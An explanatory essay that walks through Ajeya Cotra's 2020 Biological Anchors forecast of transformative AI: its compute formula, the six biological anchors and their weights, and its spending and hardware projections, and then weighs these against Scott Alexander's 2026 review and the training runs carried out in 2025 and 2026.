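# Scott Alexander's 2026 review of Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors forecast

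## The 2020 report, the 2026 essay and the terms they use

Bio Anchors is the short name for a forecast of when artificial intelligence might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, released it in 2020 as a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, using the human brain as her main comparison, and then estimated when somebody might be able to pay for it. Her median estimate was around 2050. On 12 February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He found most of its premises right but its date about twenty years too late. He attributed most of the error to one input, the speed at which researchers learn to train an equally good AI with less computation.

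Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He praises Cotra for betting that AI would keep improving mainly because companies would put more computation into it, and that the improvement would be steady enough to measure. Companies have since built the giant data centres that her spending forecast implied. But Alexander says she got the rate wrong. Her inputs had computation, adjusted for better algorithms, multiplying by about 3.6 a year. He compares this with a figure of 10.7, drawn from the data of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. Most of the gap comes from the algorithms, which he says improved by 200% a year, while she had assumed 30%.

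Alexander is less consistent about how many inputs were wrong. Near the essay's end he writes that misjudging one parameter can ruin a whole project, but the corrected forecast he describes there changes two, the growth of computation and algorithmic progress. He adds that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have made the date nearly right. Anyone can check that claim, because the core of the model is a short calculation.

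### Why Open Philanthropy wanted a date

Cotra had studied electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, where she founded a student group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Open Philanthropy is the largest funder to come out of that movement's concern with AI. In his first review of the report, *Biological Anchors*, Alexander (2022) estimated that the foundation had $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety, and expected the forecast to affect millions of dollars of grants.

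Cotra told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the foundation wanted to know whether there was a good case for a chance in the tens of percent that the technology would arrive within ten to twenty years. Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders, had written in 2016 that the chance was at least 10% by 2036, and Cotra's work partly tested that number.

If the answer was yes, Open Philanthropy would move money towards AI and away from other risks. It could also be opinionated about where the money went, because on so short a horizon there was a fair chance that it already knew which institutions would build the technology and roughly what kind of system they would build. If Cotra had found no plausible story for the next thirty years, she told Filan, slower investments would have looked better, such as working with high school students, trying to influence political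 parties, or spreading habits of careful reasoning over a generation. It would have made more sense to talk to people whose children might become researchers than to the machine learning researchers of 2020.

Earlier forecasters had mostly asked when a computer as powerful as a brain would become cheap. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces this approach to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI for 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, writing around 2000, each predicted the late 2020s. Cotra thought such forecasts left out the computation needed to find a program to run on that computer. Finding the program, which currently means training a neural network, takes far more computation than running it. She also told Filan that people tended to fall into two camps, one expecting AI any day now and the other in about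 seventy years, and that both were too confident given how little anyone knew. Her own forecast was a single broad hump of probability between the two.

The document itself was provisional, and Cotra labelled it so. It grew out of conversations with two of the foundation's technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, though Cotra wrote that the conclusions were her own and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. With appendices it runs to over 200 pages in four parts. When she posted it to the forum LessWrong, under the title *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that she had concentrated on the structure of the framework and that many of the input values were still in flux. She asked readers not to pass the main graphs around on social media. They read it as a landmark anyway, and the arguments over it have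 now run for six years:

- September 2020: Cotra posts the draft. The model's median is 2052, which she rounds to 2050.
- Late 2021: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk who expected AI sooner, rejects the whole method in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works".
- February 2022: Alexander publishes his first review, a long explanation of the report and of Yudkowsky's attack on it.
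- August 2022: Cotra moves her own median forward to about 2040.
- January 2023: Tom Davidson publishes a successor model in which AI speeds up AI research.
- February 2025: John Crox puts newer data into Davidson's model and gets a date around 2030.
- February 2026: Alexander publishes the second review, relying heavily on Crox.

### The units and the model

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Forecasters use FLOP to measure the size of a training run, the long computation in which a developer adjusts a neural network's parameters (its internal numbers) until the network performs well. This measure is the total number of operations, as distinct from a machine's speed, which is in FLOP per second.

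The quantities are so large that people in the field count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-3, the most advanced language model when Cotra was writing, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. In his 2022 review, Alexander used a Japanese supercomputer capable of 10^17 FLOP per second for comparison. At full speed, that machine could train GPT-3 in a million seconds, or about twelve days. A run of 10^30 FLOP is seven orders of magnitude larger and would take the same machine about 300,000 years. Cotra's main estimates for transformative AI start at around 10^31 FLOP.

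A large training run becomes feasible as developers perform more operations and as algorithms improve. A developer's budget multiplied by the number of operations a dollar buys gives the number of operations its chips carry out, which Epoch AI calls physical FLOP in its own forecasting model. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute combines the two. For example, if a company in 2025 performs ten times as many operations as it did in 2020, and new methods have cut the operations needed for any given result to a third, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold relative to 2020, while its physical FLOP has grown tenfold.

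With these terms the model fits in one line. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year, y, in which

S(y) × P(y) × A(y) ≥ R

where S is the most that any developer would spend on one training run, P is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, A is the gain from better algorithms since 2020 (so A is 1 in 2020), and R is the training requirement: the FLOP it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra arranged the same condition slightly differently, with A on the right-hand side as a divisor, so that the requirement shrinks each year while the computation on offer grows.

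R is by far the least certain of the four. Cotra told Filan that the model's estimate of R spans about 22 orders of magnitude, a range she based on several comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the title. Because R is a range of possible values, the model produces a probability for every year, and 2052 is the year in which that probability passes one half.

A made-up example helps explain why Alexander worries more about A than about R. Suppose the requirement is ten orders of magnitude above what developers can afford today, and effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so the wait is twenty years. If R turns out to be ten times larger than expected, the wait grows by two years. If effective compute instead grows by a full order of magnitude a year, the wait shrinks by ten years. Cotra's curves eventually flatten out, but the asymmetry still applies. Even a modest-looking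 mistake in the yearly rate compounds, unlike a one-time mistake in the size of the requirement. The comparison depends on how large each mistake is, and an R that is wrong by eight orders of magnitude would matter more than almost anything else.

### What Cotra forecast and what Alexander scores

Cotra forecast when transformative AI, or TAI, would arrive. The term comes from Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares several definitions, objects that it is "far from obvious" what a change on that scale would consist of. Cotra quantifies the change by defining TAI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double every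 two and a half. Annual growth would rise from roughly 3% to about 32%.

The definition doesn't specify what the AI looks like or how it works. When Filan suggested that this might make it hard to know what one was forecasting, Cotra agreed that it made the forecast less concrete. She thought this was worthwhile because it avoided arguments about whether a machine can love, or whether one program or many would do the work. But she had to narrow the definition to get something she could calculate. The model concerns a single trained system, general enough that many copies of it working across the 2020 economy would set off the acceleration. The date it gives is the year in which the computation for training that system becomes affordable.

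So the forecast is two steps away from the arrival of TAI, and Cotra named ways each step could fail. TAI might come earlier than the model's date if a collection of specialised programs transformed the economy before anyone could afford the one general system, or later if developers had the computation but lacked suitable data or training environments. Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, complained that much of Yudkowsky's criticism conflated the report's estimates of computation with an overall judgement about when TAI will come. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament treated the two separately. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, an analysis of that tournament, found that their own dates for TAI were later than the dates Cotra's model produced from their answers.

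Alexander uses the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) throughout, meaning roughly an AI as capable as people across most cognitive work. Cotra considered TAI (transformative AI) slightly broader, because a transformative system could have gaps in its abilities, and might be somewhat less capable than a person overall, as long as it automated enough work to change the economic growth rate. A fully human-level system could also exist for some years before its effects reach the growth statistics, in which case it would be AGI but not yet TAI.

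Suppose a company trains an AI in 2033 that can do any job a person can do from a computer. Suppose also that a richer rival could have paid for the same training run in 2031, and that world economic growth reaches ten times its old pace in 2038. The correct forecast would then be 2033 for AGI, 2031 for affordability, and 2038 for transformed growth. A prediction of 2035 would be two years too late for AGI, four years too late for affordability, and three years too early for transformed growth.

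Alexander does some of this mixing in the essay. He gives a median of 2053 for Bio Anchors, 2043 for Davidson and 2030 for Crox's recalculation, all as dates for AGI. Cotra was forecasting when a transformative system would become affordable. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional, and Crox describes his result as a date for full economic automation, which is a higher bar than Cotra's.

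The change of vocabulary probably matters little at the median. Cotra thought the reasons for an earlier and a later arrival roughly cancelled, so she stated a median of 2050 after computing 2052. In a 2022 visual guide to the report, Epoch AI guessed that she would have used the same biological comparisons under a somewhat different definition of TAI. A twenty-year error is much larger than any the change of vocabulary could produce by itself.

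The distinction matters more for early dates, which are now the ones in dispute. According to the same guide, Cotra held that the model overstates the probability of TAI at early dates, because there is less time to clear unforeseen bottlenecks, and understates it at late ones. By her reasoning, if a corrected model showed the computation becoming affordable around 2030, TAI itself would be expected somewhat later. Labelling the model's output "AGI" obscures that adjustment.

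It also affects what "twenty years too late" can mean. The world economy is not doubling every two and a half years, and nobody has trained a system that has made it do so. The twenty years are therefore the gap between Cotra's forecast and more recent ones, which Alexander says now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He may well be right about the true date, but the event that would settle it has not happened. Anyone can already check three of the four terms in the formula against records: the money, the price of computation and the progress in algorithms. Nobody can check R until somebody succeeds, and even a successful training run would only show how much computation was enough, since a more efficient developer might have managed with less. Cotra had to estimate R from indirect evidence, and she devoted most of the report to doing so.

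## How the report estimated the computation that transformative AI needs

Cotra based her estimate of the training requirement on a "virtual human", a program that could do any work a person can do remotely, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person. She thought such a program would have transformed the economy of 2020. It might be more than such a transformation requires, though she doubted it was far more. So she took the computation a human brain performs, adjusted it to estimate the size of a transformative model, and then estimated the computation needed to train a model of that size.

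### From the brain to the size of a model

The brain figure came from a separate report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires about once a second. If each firing is equivalent to between one and ten FLOP, the brain performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. This ignores any computation inside the neurons. Cotra explained to Filan that because neurons are about a thousand times rarer than synapses, they would dominate the total only if each did more than a thousand times as much work as a synapse. Carlsmith looked for hidden computation of this kind and found most of the candidates implausible. He was still far from certain, and in his report, hosted by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), he warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. He puts the chance that matching the brain takes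 more than 10^21 FLOP per second at under 10%.

Cotra then raised the central figure tenfold. She subtracted about one order of magnitude because a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person, and added about two because engineers tend to build things less efficiently than evolution does. An eye, for example, has a much higher resolution than a camera, is smaller, and takes fewer resources to make. That gave her 10^16 FLOP per second for a model built with the methods of 2020. She also compared existing AI systems with animals of similar computing power, which Alexander found baffling. In *Biological Anchors* he reports her view that AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft, was about as impressive as a honeybee, and asks what ability she was comparing.

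A computer can run the same model quickly or slowly, so Cotra counts FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model that processes 3,000 to 4,000 words a second, using a thousand times the brain's FLOP per second, does about as much computation per subjective second as a person.

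Cotra then converted computation into a number of parameters, because larger networks need more training data. Ordinary neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input. Cotra guessed that a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, based on how often synapses fire and how fast people talk, read and react. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running on 10^16 FLOP per second could have 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3×10^14 parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3's 175 billion.

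### The training formula

Cotra calculates the computation for a whole training run as

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

where

- F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, here 10^16.
- H is the effective horizon length, the subjective seconds of experience that go into one training example.
- P is the number of parameters, here 3×10^14.
- K·P^α is the number of training examples the model needs. K and α describe how that number grows with the size of the model.

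The number of examples times the length of each gives the model's total experience in subjective seconds, and F converts that experience into FLOP.

K and α come from theory and from the data needs of existing networks. The model draws both from ranges, but in one worked example Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. Because α is below 1, a network ten times larger needs only about six times as many examples. With these values, a transformative model needs

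1,700 × (3×10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5×10^14 examples,

or about two for every parameter. If each example takes one subjective second, the run comes to

10^16 × 1 × 6.5×10^14 = 6.5×10^30 FLOP,

or roughly 10^31. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a price Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, that would have cost about $65 trillion, around three times the annual output of the United States.

The model's size affects this calculation twice, because a larger model does more computation per second and also needs more examples. A tenfold error in the brain estimate therefore produces about a sixtyfold error in the estimate of training computation. Cotra told Filan that the brain's FLOP per second was the most important number to get right, because all her estimates of the required computation use it, directly or indirectly.

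The formula multiplies by the horizon once. Lengthening only the horizon, from one subjective second per example to one subjective year, raises the computation that the same model needs from about 10^31 FLOP to about 2×10^38 FLOP.

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, 2023) later tested whether the horizon acts as a multiplier. In a toy task built from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten-digit images, lengthening the horizon mostly changed the scaling law's coefficient rather than its exponent, as the formula assumes. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a post about the same work, adds that the multiplier varied a lot between environments. The result supports the form of Cotra's equation but doesn't help much with choosing H for a transformative model.

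### How long a model must wait for feedback

Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, she said, was H, which is roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it is doing well. A language model gets feedback after every word it predicts. A StarCraft program may get feedback only after a ten-minute game, and a model working on a hard mathematics problem might get it only after an hour. Feedback takes even longer in evolution, because an animal has to live for months or years before it reproduces or fails to.

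A long horizon is different from noisy feedback. Suppose a trainer tells an image classifier whether it was right only half of the time. The classifier needs more images, but a computer can process them all in parallel. Making a cup of coffee gives a perfectly clear result, but only after a series of steps that have to happen in order. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones. She expected horizons to grow, because they already had. Researchers in 2015 trained programs on Atari games with settings that made them care about the next seven seconds, while by 2020 the equivalent for StarCraft and Dota, another video game, was five to ten minutes. (METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses "time horizon" for something else, the length of task that a trained AI can complete.)

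Cotra based her case for a very long horizon on how slowly neural networks learn. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet in 2020 it was much less useful than a person for almost any job involving language. AlphaStar played 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, whereas human professionals train for a few years. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do in order to take over a wide range of jobs or do research too fast for human scientists to keep up. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters, had not become dramatically more efficient in decades of use. So she guessed that developers would have to train a model to be a good learner, which is called meta-learning. Natural selection had apparently done this to animal brains, over generations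 that lasted months or years. If it takes a generation to tell which of two similar brains learns better, a generation is the natural first guess for H.

Cotra answered the objection that meta-learning had produced little by 2020 by estimating the cost of training a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one subjective hour, 3×10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, which put the model somewhere between a bee and a mouse. The formula gives 2×10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million. (Her printed calculation has 10^11 where the number of parameters should be, but the answer only works with 3×10^9.) Nobody had a good commercial reason to spend that much on learning video games, so she didn't take the absence of such a model as strong evidence against meta-learning.

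She also gave several reasons why H might turn out much shorter:

- People can reward behaviour that pays off later. Children brush their teeth for an adult's immediate approval, long before it makes any difference to their teeth.
- Developers might train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain the steps together to make a harder decision, and then train the model to imitate the result.
- Skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones, as the rules of arithmetic do.
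- The long-term part of a task may be simple, or a model may get by without doing it well. OpenAI's Dota program beat human players in games of about twenty minutes with a horizon of only two, because its excellent fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

Most real tasks would mix skills with different horizons, and the average horizon is extremely sensitive to the mixture. Cotra illustrated this with a series of timescales from one subjective second to a billion. In her example, developers devote a fraction q of the training data to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what remains to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Cotra at first expected long-horizon skills to account for most of the computation, but ended up very unsure. Different intuitions about this seemed to her to explain much of the disagreement about timelines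 among the people she had talked to.

She dealt with the uncertainty by dividing the range into three hypotheses, each spanning a factor of a thousand:

- Short horizon: 1 second to 17 minutes, with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP.
- Medium horizon: 17 minutes to about 12 days, with a median of 3×10^34.
- Long horizon: about 12 days to 32 years, with a median of 10^38.

These medians don't quite match the single-value calculation. The middle of the short range is 32 seconds, for which the formula gives 2×10^32, closer to the 10^32 in Epoch AI's guide. Some of the gap may come from rounding and from the ranges the model uses for K and α. The gap is small compared with the seven orders of magnitude between the short and long cases.

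### Genome, lifetime and evolution

Cotra spent less time on the other three hypotheses, and they carry a quarter of the total weight between them.

The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation but uses far fewer parameters. Evolution searched through genomes rather than all possible brains, and a human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information. Cotra therefore set P at 7.5×10^8, one parameter per byte, with a horizon of 1 to 32 years to match the generations over which evolution worked. The median is about 3×10^33 FLOP.

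She doubted that researchers could design such a network soon, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step, compared with 100 at most in a typical network. She found the hypothesis more plausible as a guess about ordinary networks, in which perhaps only a genome's worth of the learning has to happen over long horizons. But there was evidence against this version too. If a genome's worth of parameters were enough, the model that learns video games would have cost only two or three million dollars to train, yet researchers had tried meta-learning without producing anything like it.

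The lifetime anchor gives the lowest estimate. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP, which is only about ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar. Cotra multiplied the brain's total by a thousand, "somewhat arbitrarily", to get a median of 10^27, because GPT-3 had already been trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text without becoming transformative, and babies may be born with knowledge that a network has to learn, such as what a face looks like. She also cited a brief investigation by Christiano, which found that human-made things tend to cost between a thousand and a hundred thousand times more to produce than their natural counterparts.

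At the other extreme, the evolution anchor assumes that developers would have to repeat the work of natural selection, starting from the first animals with neurons. Cotra estimated that this period lasted 600 million years, or about 10^16 seconds. She then needed to estimate the total computation in animals' nervous systems at a typical moment.

About 10^21 nematodes, which are tiny worms, are alive at any time. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so Cotra estimated that each worm performs 10,000 FLOP per second, or about 10^25 for all of them together. Seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, perform 7×10^24, nearly as much. But people have been numerous for only a tiny part of the period, while animals with very small nervous systems have probably been abundant throughout. Cotra therefore treated the average ancestor as a nematode and the average population as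 10^21. Multiplying 10^25 FLOP per second by 10^16 seconds gives 10^41 FLOP.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts this anchor at 10^45, which is ten thousand times too high. Alexander also jokes that the anchor leaves out every animal except nematodes as a rounding error, and that this is correct. This fairly describes how Cotra handled all of evolutionary history, but by her numbers humans alone now do almost as much computation as nematodes.

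Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* also gives Cotra's figure as 10^41, and their own estimates suggest this is, if anything, too high. They calculated how many FLOP the energy Earth has received from the Sun could have powered at the efficiency of a human brain or a human body, which gave upper limits of 6×10^40 and 2×10^40. Alexander's slip makes little difference to the forecast, because the evolution anchor has a small weight and is far above the median with either number.

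Cotra thought researchers could improve on natural selection, for instance by using smaller populations and giving clearer signals of success. She still left the median at 10^41, partly to compensate for things she had omitted, such as the computation that simulating the DNA of very simple animals might take.

### Combining the six hypotheses

Before combining the hypotheses, Cotra reduced the probabilities they gave to low amounts of computation. The lifetime anchor implied a substantial chance that somebody could already have trained transformative AI with the 10^23 FLOP used for AlphaStar, at a cost of around a million dollars. She thought a company would have done it by then if it were that cheap. So she set the probability of anything below 10^23 FLOP to zero, reduced the probabilities between 10^23 and 10^27 by less as the computation grew, and left those above 10^27 unchanged. This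 removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon hypothesis's, but less than 5% of any other's. The lifetime anchor's median rose to 10^28 FLOP.

She also kept 10% for the possibility that all six were too low. She could see a case for 25%, but not for 50%, because neural networks had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution needed. By her figures, AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than one second of evolution. She assumed that transformative AI won't arrive this century in the 10% of cases where even 10^41 FLOP falls short, so the model's probability can never rise above 90%.

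Cotra chose the weights mostly by estimating the probability that a given amount of computation, or less, would be enough. She put this at 90% for the evolution anchor. She put it at 80% for the long-horizon hypothesis, which she regarded as a cautious default because it assumes a brain-sized network, ordinary data needs and no shortcuts. The three hypotheses requiring the least computation got a combined 35%. She gave the largest single share to the medium horizon because she thought some mixture of shortcuts could plausibly shorten a horizon of months to hours or days, and was less confident that it could be shortened to minutes.

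| Hypothesis | Main assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About a thousand times the computation of a brain growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, but only a genome's worth of parameters | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
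| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after up to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the nervous-system computation of our ancestors | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra's report uses six anchors, though Alexander's essay mentions five. Epoch AI's guide at one point counts four, treating the three horizons as a single anchor. The guide also swaps two of the weights, giving the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%.

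Part 3 of the report graphs the combined distribution but doesn't state its median, which can be estimated roughly from the weights. The three hypotheses that require the least computation account for the first 35% of the probability and the medium horizon for the next 30%, so the median lies near the middle of the medium-horizon range, at around 3×10^34 FLOP. Overlap between the distributions probably raises the median slightly. Alexander says the model has to cross twelve orders of magnitude, starting from GPT-3's 10^23, which implies 10^35. A reasonable estimate is therefore between 3×10^34 and 10^35 FLOP, or 300 billion to a trillion times the computation of GPT-3, before any allowance for better algorithms.

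Cotra told Filan that the weights were the most subjective part of the exercise, and they drew nearly all of the criticism. The median hardly moved when she gave all six anchors equal weight, or when she used only the three horizons. The table shows why, since the middle of the six medians falls between the genome's 3×10^33 and the medium horizon's 3×10^34. Alexander makes a similar point when he writes that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, but they cancel only at the median. Cotra conceded to Filan that equal weights gave quite different probabilities for the next five or ten years, the period Open Philanthropy cared most about. Those probabilities depend on how seriously one takes the hypotheses that require the least computation.

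## How the report projected affordable computation, and what companies then built

Cotra's next step was to estimate when a developer could pay for so large a training run. She expected spending to rise very quickly between 2020 and 2025 and more slowly afterwards, so her projection starts in 2025. Her spreadsheet contains these best guesses:

- A dollar buys 4×10^17 FLOP in 2025.
- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until a dollar buys 10^24 FLOP.
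- The most expensive training run of 2025 costs $1 billion, in 2020 dollars.
- Spending on the largest run then doubles every two years.
- Nobody spends more than 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy on one run, and that economy grows by 3% a year.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the analysis of the 2022 forecasting tournament, collected Cotra's reasons for these numbers. Spending on the largest training run had to double about every six months to reach $1 billion by 2025. Cotra thought this fitted the recent pace and what companies such as Google could afford. For later years, she asked how much a company would spend if it thought it could train a transformative model. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019. Large technology companies tend to be worth about ten times their cash, and Cotra guessed that such a company could borrow 10% to 50%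 of its value for the project, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion.

Cotra concluded that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the project by about 2040. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would bring the total to between two and ten times the cost of the final run, so she allowed $100 billion for that run. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years requires spending to double every 2.3 years, which she rounded to two. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* uses 2.5 years, and Cotra accepted that figure when she reviewed it. The 1% cap comes from two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme about 3.6%, over its four peak years.

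Cotra was less comfortable with her forecast of the price of computation, which she called "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she hadn't interviewed any hardware experts or read the industry's own forecasts. Prices had fallen more slowly between 2008 and 2018 than in earlier decades, but the faster trend had lasted much longer, and Nvidia's new A100 chip was a large improvement on its predecessor. She also expected a one-time gain of about sixfold from designing chips specifically for deep learning. She trusted her price forecasts for the years up to about 2040 much more than those for later years.

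### From the inputs to 2052

In 2025 the projection gives $10^9 × 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar = 4×10^26 FLOP. Five years later a dollar buys four times as much and the largest run costs 5.7 times as much, so a developer can afford about 9×10^27 FLOP. Physical compute therefore grows by a factor of about 1.87 a year. The table below extends this calculation, with spending doubling every two years until it reaches the cap in about 2042. Cotra instead lengthened the doubling time gradually, so her figures for the later years are somewhat lower.

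| Year | FLOP per dollar | Cost of largest run | Affordable physical FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4×10^17 | $1 billion | 4×10^26 |
| 2030 | 1.6×10^18 | $5.7 billion | 9×10^27 |
| 2040 | 2.6×10^19 | $180 billion | 5×10^30 |
| 2052 | 7×10^20 | $540 billion | 4×10^32 |

The middle of Cotra's distribution for the training requirement lies between about 3×10^34 and 10^35 FLOP, which is 80 to 260 times what a developer could afford in 2052. But Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis. Even the slowest of these rates reduces it by a factor of about 200 between 2025 and 2052. The affordable computation therefore reaches the middle of the distribution around 2052, and the probability that it is enough passes one half.

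The probabilities for other years come from the same comparison. By 2030, better algorithms would make 9×10^27 FLOP equivalent to at least a few times 10^28. This is more than the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28, but that anchor has only 5% of the weight. The short-horizon median, 10^31 in Cotra's report and 10^32 in Epoch AI's guide, is still hundreds or thousands of times higher. So the model gives a probability of about 8% by 2030. It gives about 5% by 2028, 9% or 10% by 2031, and 15% by 2036, the year for which Karnofsky had earlier claimed at least 10%. After that, the projected computation reaches the range of the medium-horizon hypothesis, which has the largest weight, and the probability rises to about 46% by 2050.

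The forecast's probability of transformative AI reaches only 78% by 2100. The report projects that a dollar will then buy 10^24 FLOP and that 1% of GDP will be about $2.2 trillion, enough for 2×10^36 FLOP. The evolution anchor requires 10^41 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude more, before accounting for algorithmic progress.

### The training runs of 2025 and 2026

By Epoch AI's count, the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Its successor, Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, the largest training run known to Epoch AI. Although the largest runs had grown more than a thousandfold since Cotra made her forecast, this was only about a quarter more than the 4×10^26 FLOP she had forecast for 2025.

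The two numbers she multiplied to get there were less accurate. Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier*, which draws on Epoch AI's database, puts the most expensive known runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. A rough check is possible with Epoch AI's method for converting FLOP into dollars, which divides the size of the run by the FLOP a chip delivers in an hour, then multiplies by the chip's hourly price. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. If it runs at 40% of that and rents for $2 an hour (round numbers, for illustration), a run of 5×10^26 FLOP takes about 350 million chip-hours and costs $700 million. So the run was probably cheaper than Cotra expected, and each dollar bought more computation.

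Cotra had noticed by 2022 that her price was too high. She revised the 2025 figure from 4×10^17 to 3.8×10^18 FLOP per dollar, for three reasons:

- The A100 was two to three times better per dollar than the chip she had used as her reference.
- Big companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had assumed.
- Developers had learned to use about half of a chip's theoretical speed, up from a third.

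Cotra's revision seems to have gone too far, since Grok 4 would have cost only $130 million at 3.8×10^18 FLOP per dollar. At the same time, she became more doubtful that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, which was a change in the right direction.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the largest training run with a published estimate for 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures that put it at nearly 10^27 calculations. Cotra's curve gives 7.5×10^26 for 2026, so her projection is still close. At the same illustrative price, the run would cost about $1.4 billion, or less if OpenAI used newer, cheaper chips.

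These comparisons slightly favor Cotra's forecast, because it also covered unpublished runs. She guessed in 2020 that the largest secret run was already two to eight times the size of AlphaStar's, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the secret runs of 2026 are.

### How fast the runs have grown

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says Cotra was "pretty close" on both spending and price. This is right for price, but for spending it depends on whether one looks at the level in 2025 or the growth she expected afterwards. The table compares her yearly growth factors with actual growth, using Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, and an older Epoch AI estimate of long-run hardware improvement.

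| Yearly growth factor | Cotra, 2020–2025 | Cotra, from 2025 | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | about 4 | 1.41 | 3.5 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.35 long-run, 1.49 since 2023 |
| Physical FLOP of the largest run | about 5 | 1.87 | 5 |

Cotra's forecast for the price of computation has held up well, even though she considered it her least reliable number. Chip performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market.

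Cotra expected spending to grow about fourfold a year until 2025 and then by only 41% a year. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that it had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 3.5. If physical compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest run of 2030 would take about 1.6×10^30 FLOP, which is around 170 times what Cotra projected and too large an error to count as "pretty close".

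Alexander also says that Cotra ignored the length of training runs, which Epoch AI finds has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. This criticism seems mistaken, because her spending figure covers the entire run. A run that lasts twice as long on the same chips costs about twice as much, so longer runs already appear in her forecast as higher spending.

It is too early to say that Cotra was wrong to forecast a slowdown. GPT-6 Astra used about twice as much computation as Grok 4, which is close to the 1.87-fold growth she forecast and far below fivefold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that data on the largest private models have been thin since early 2025, so the evidence for the fivefold trend comes mostly from years for which she also forecast about fivefold growth.

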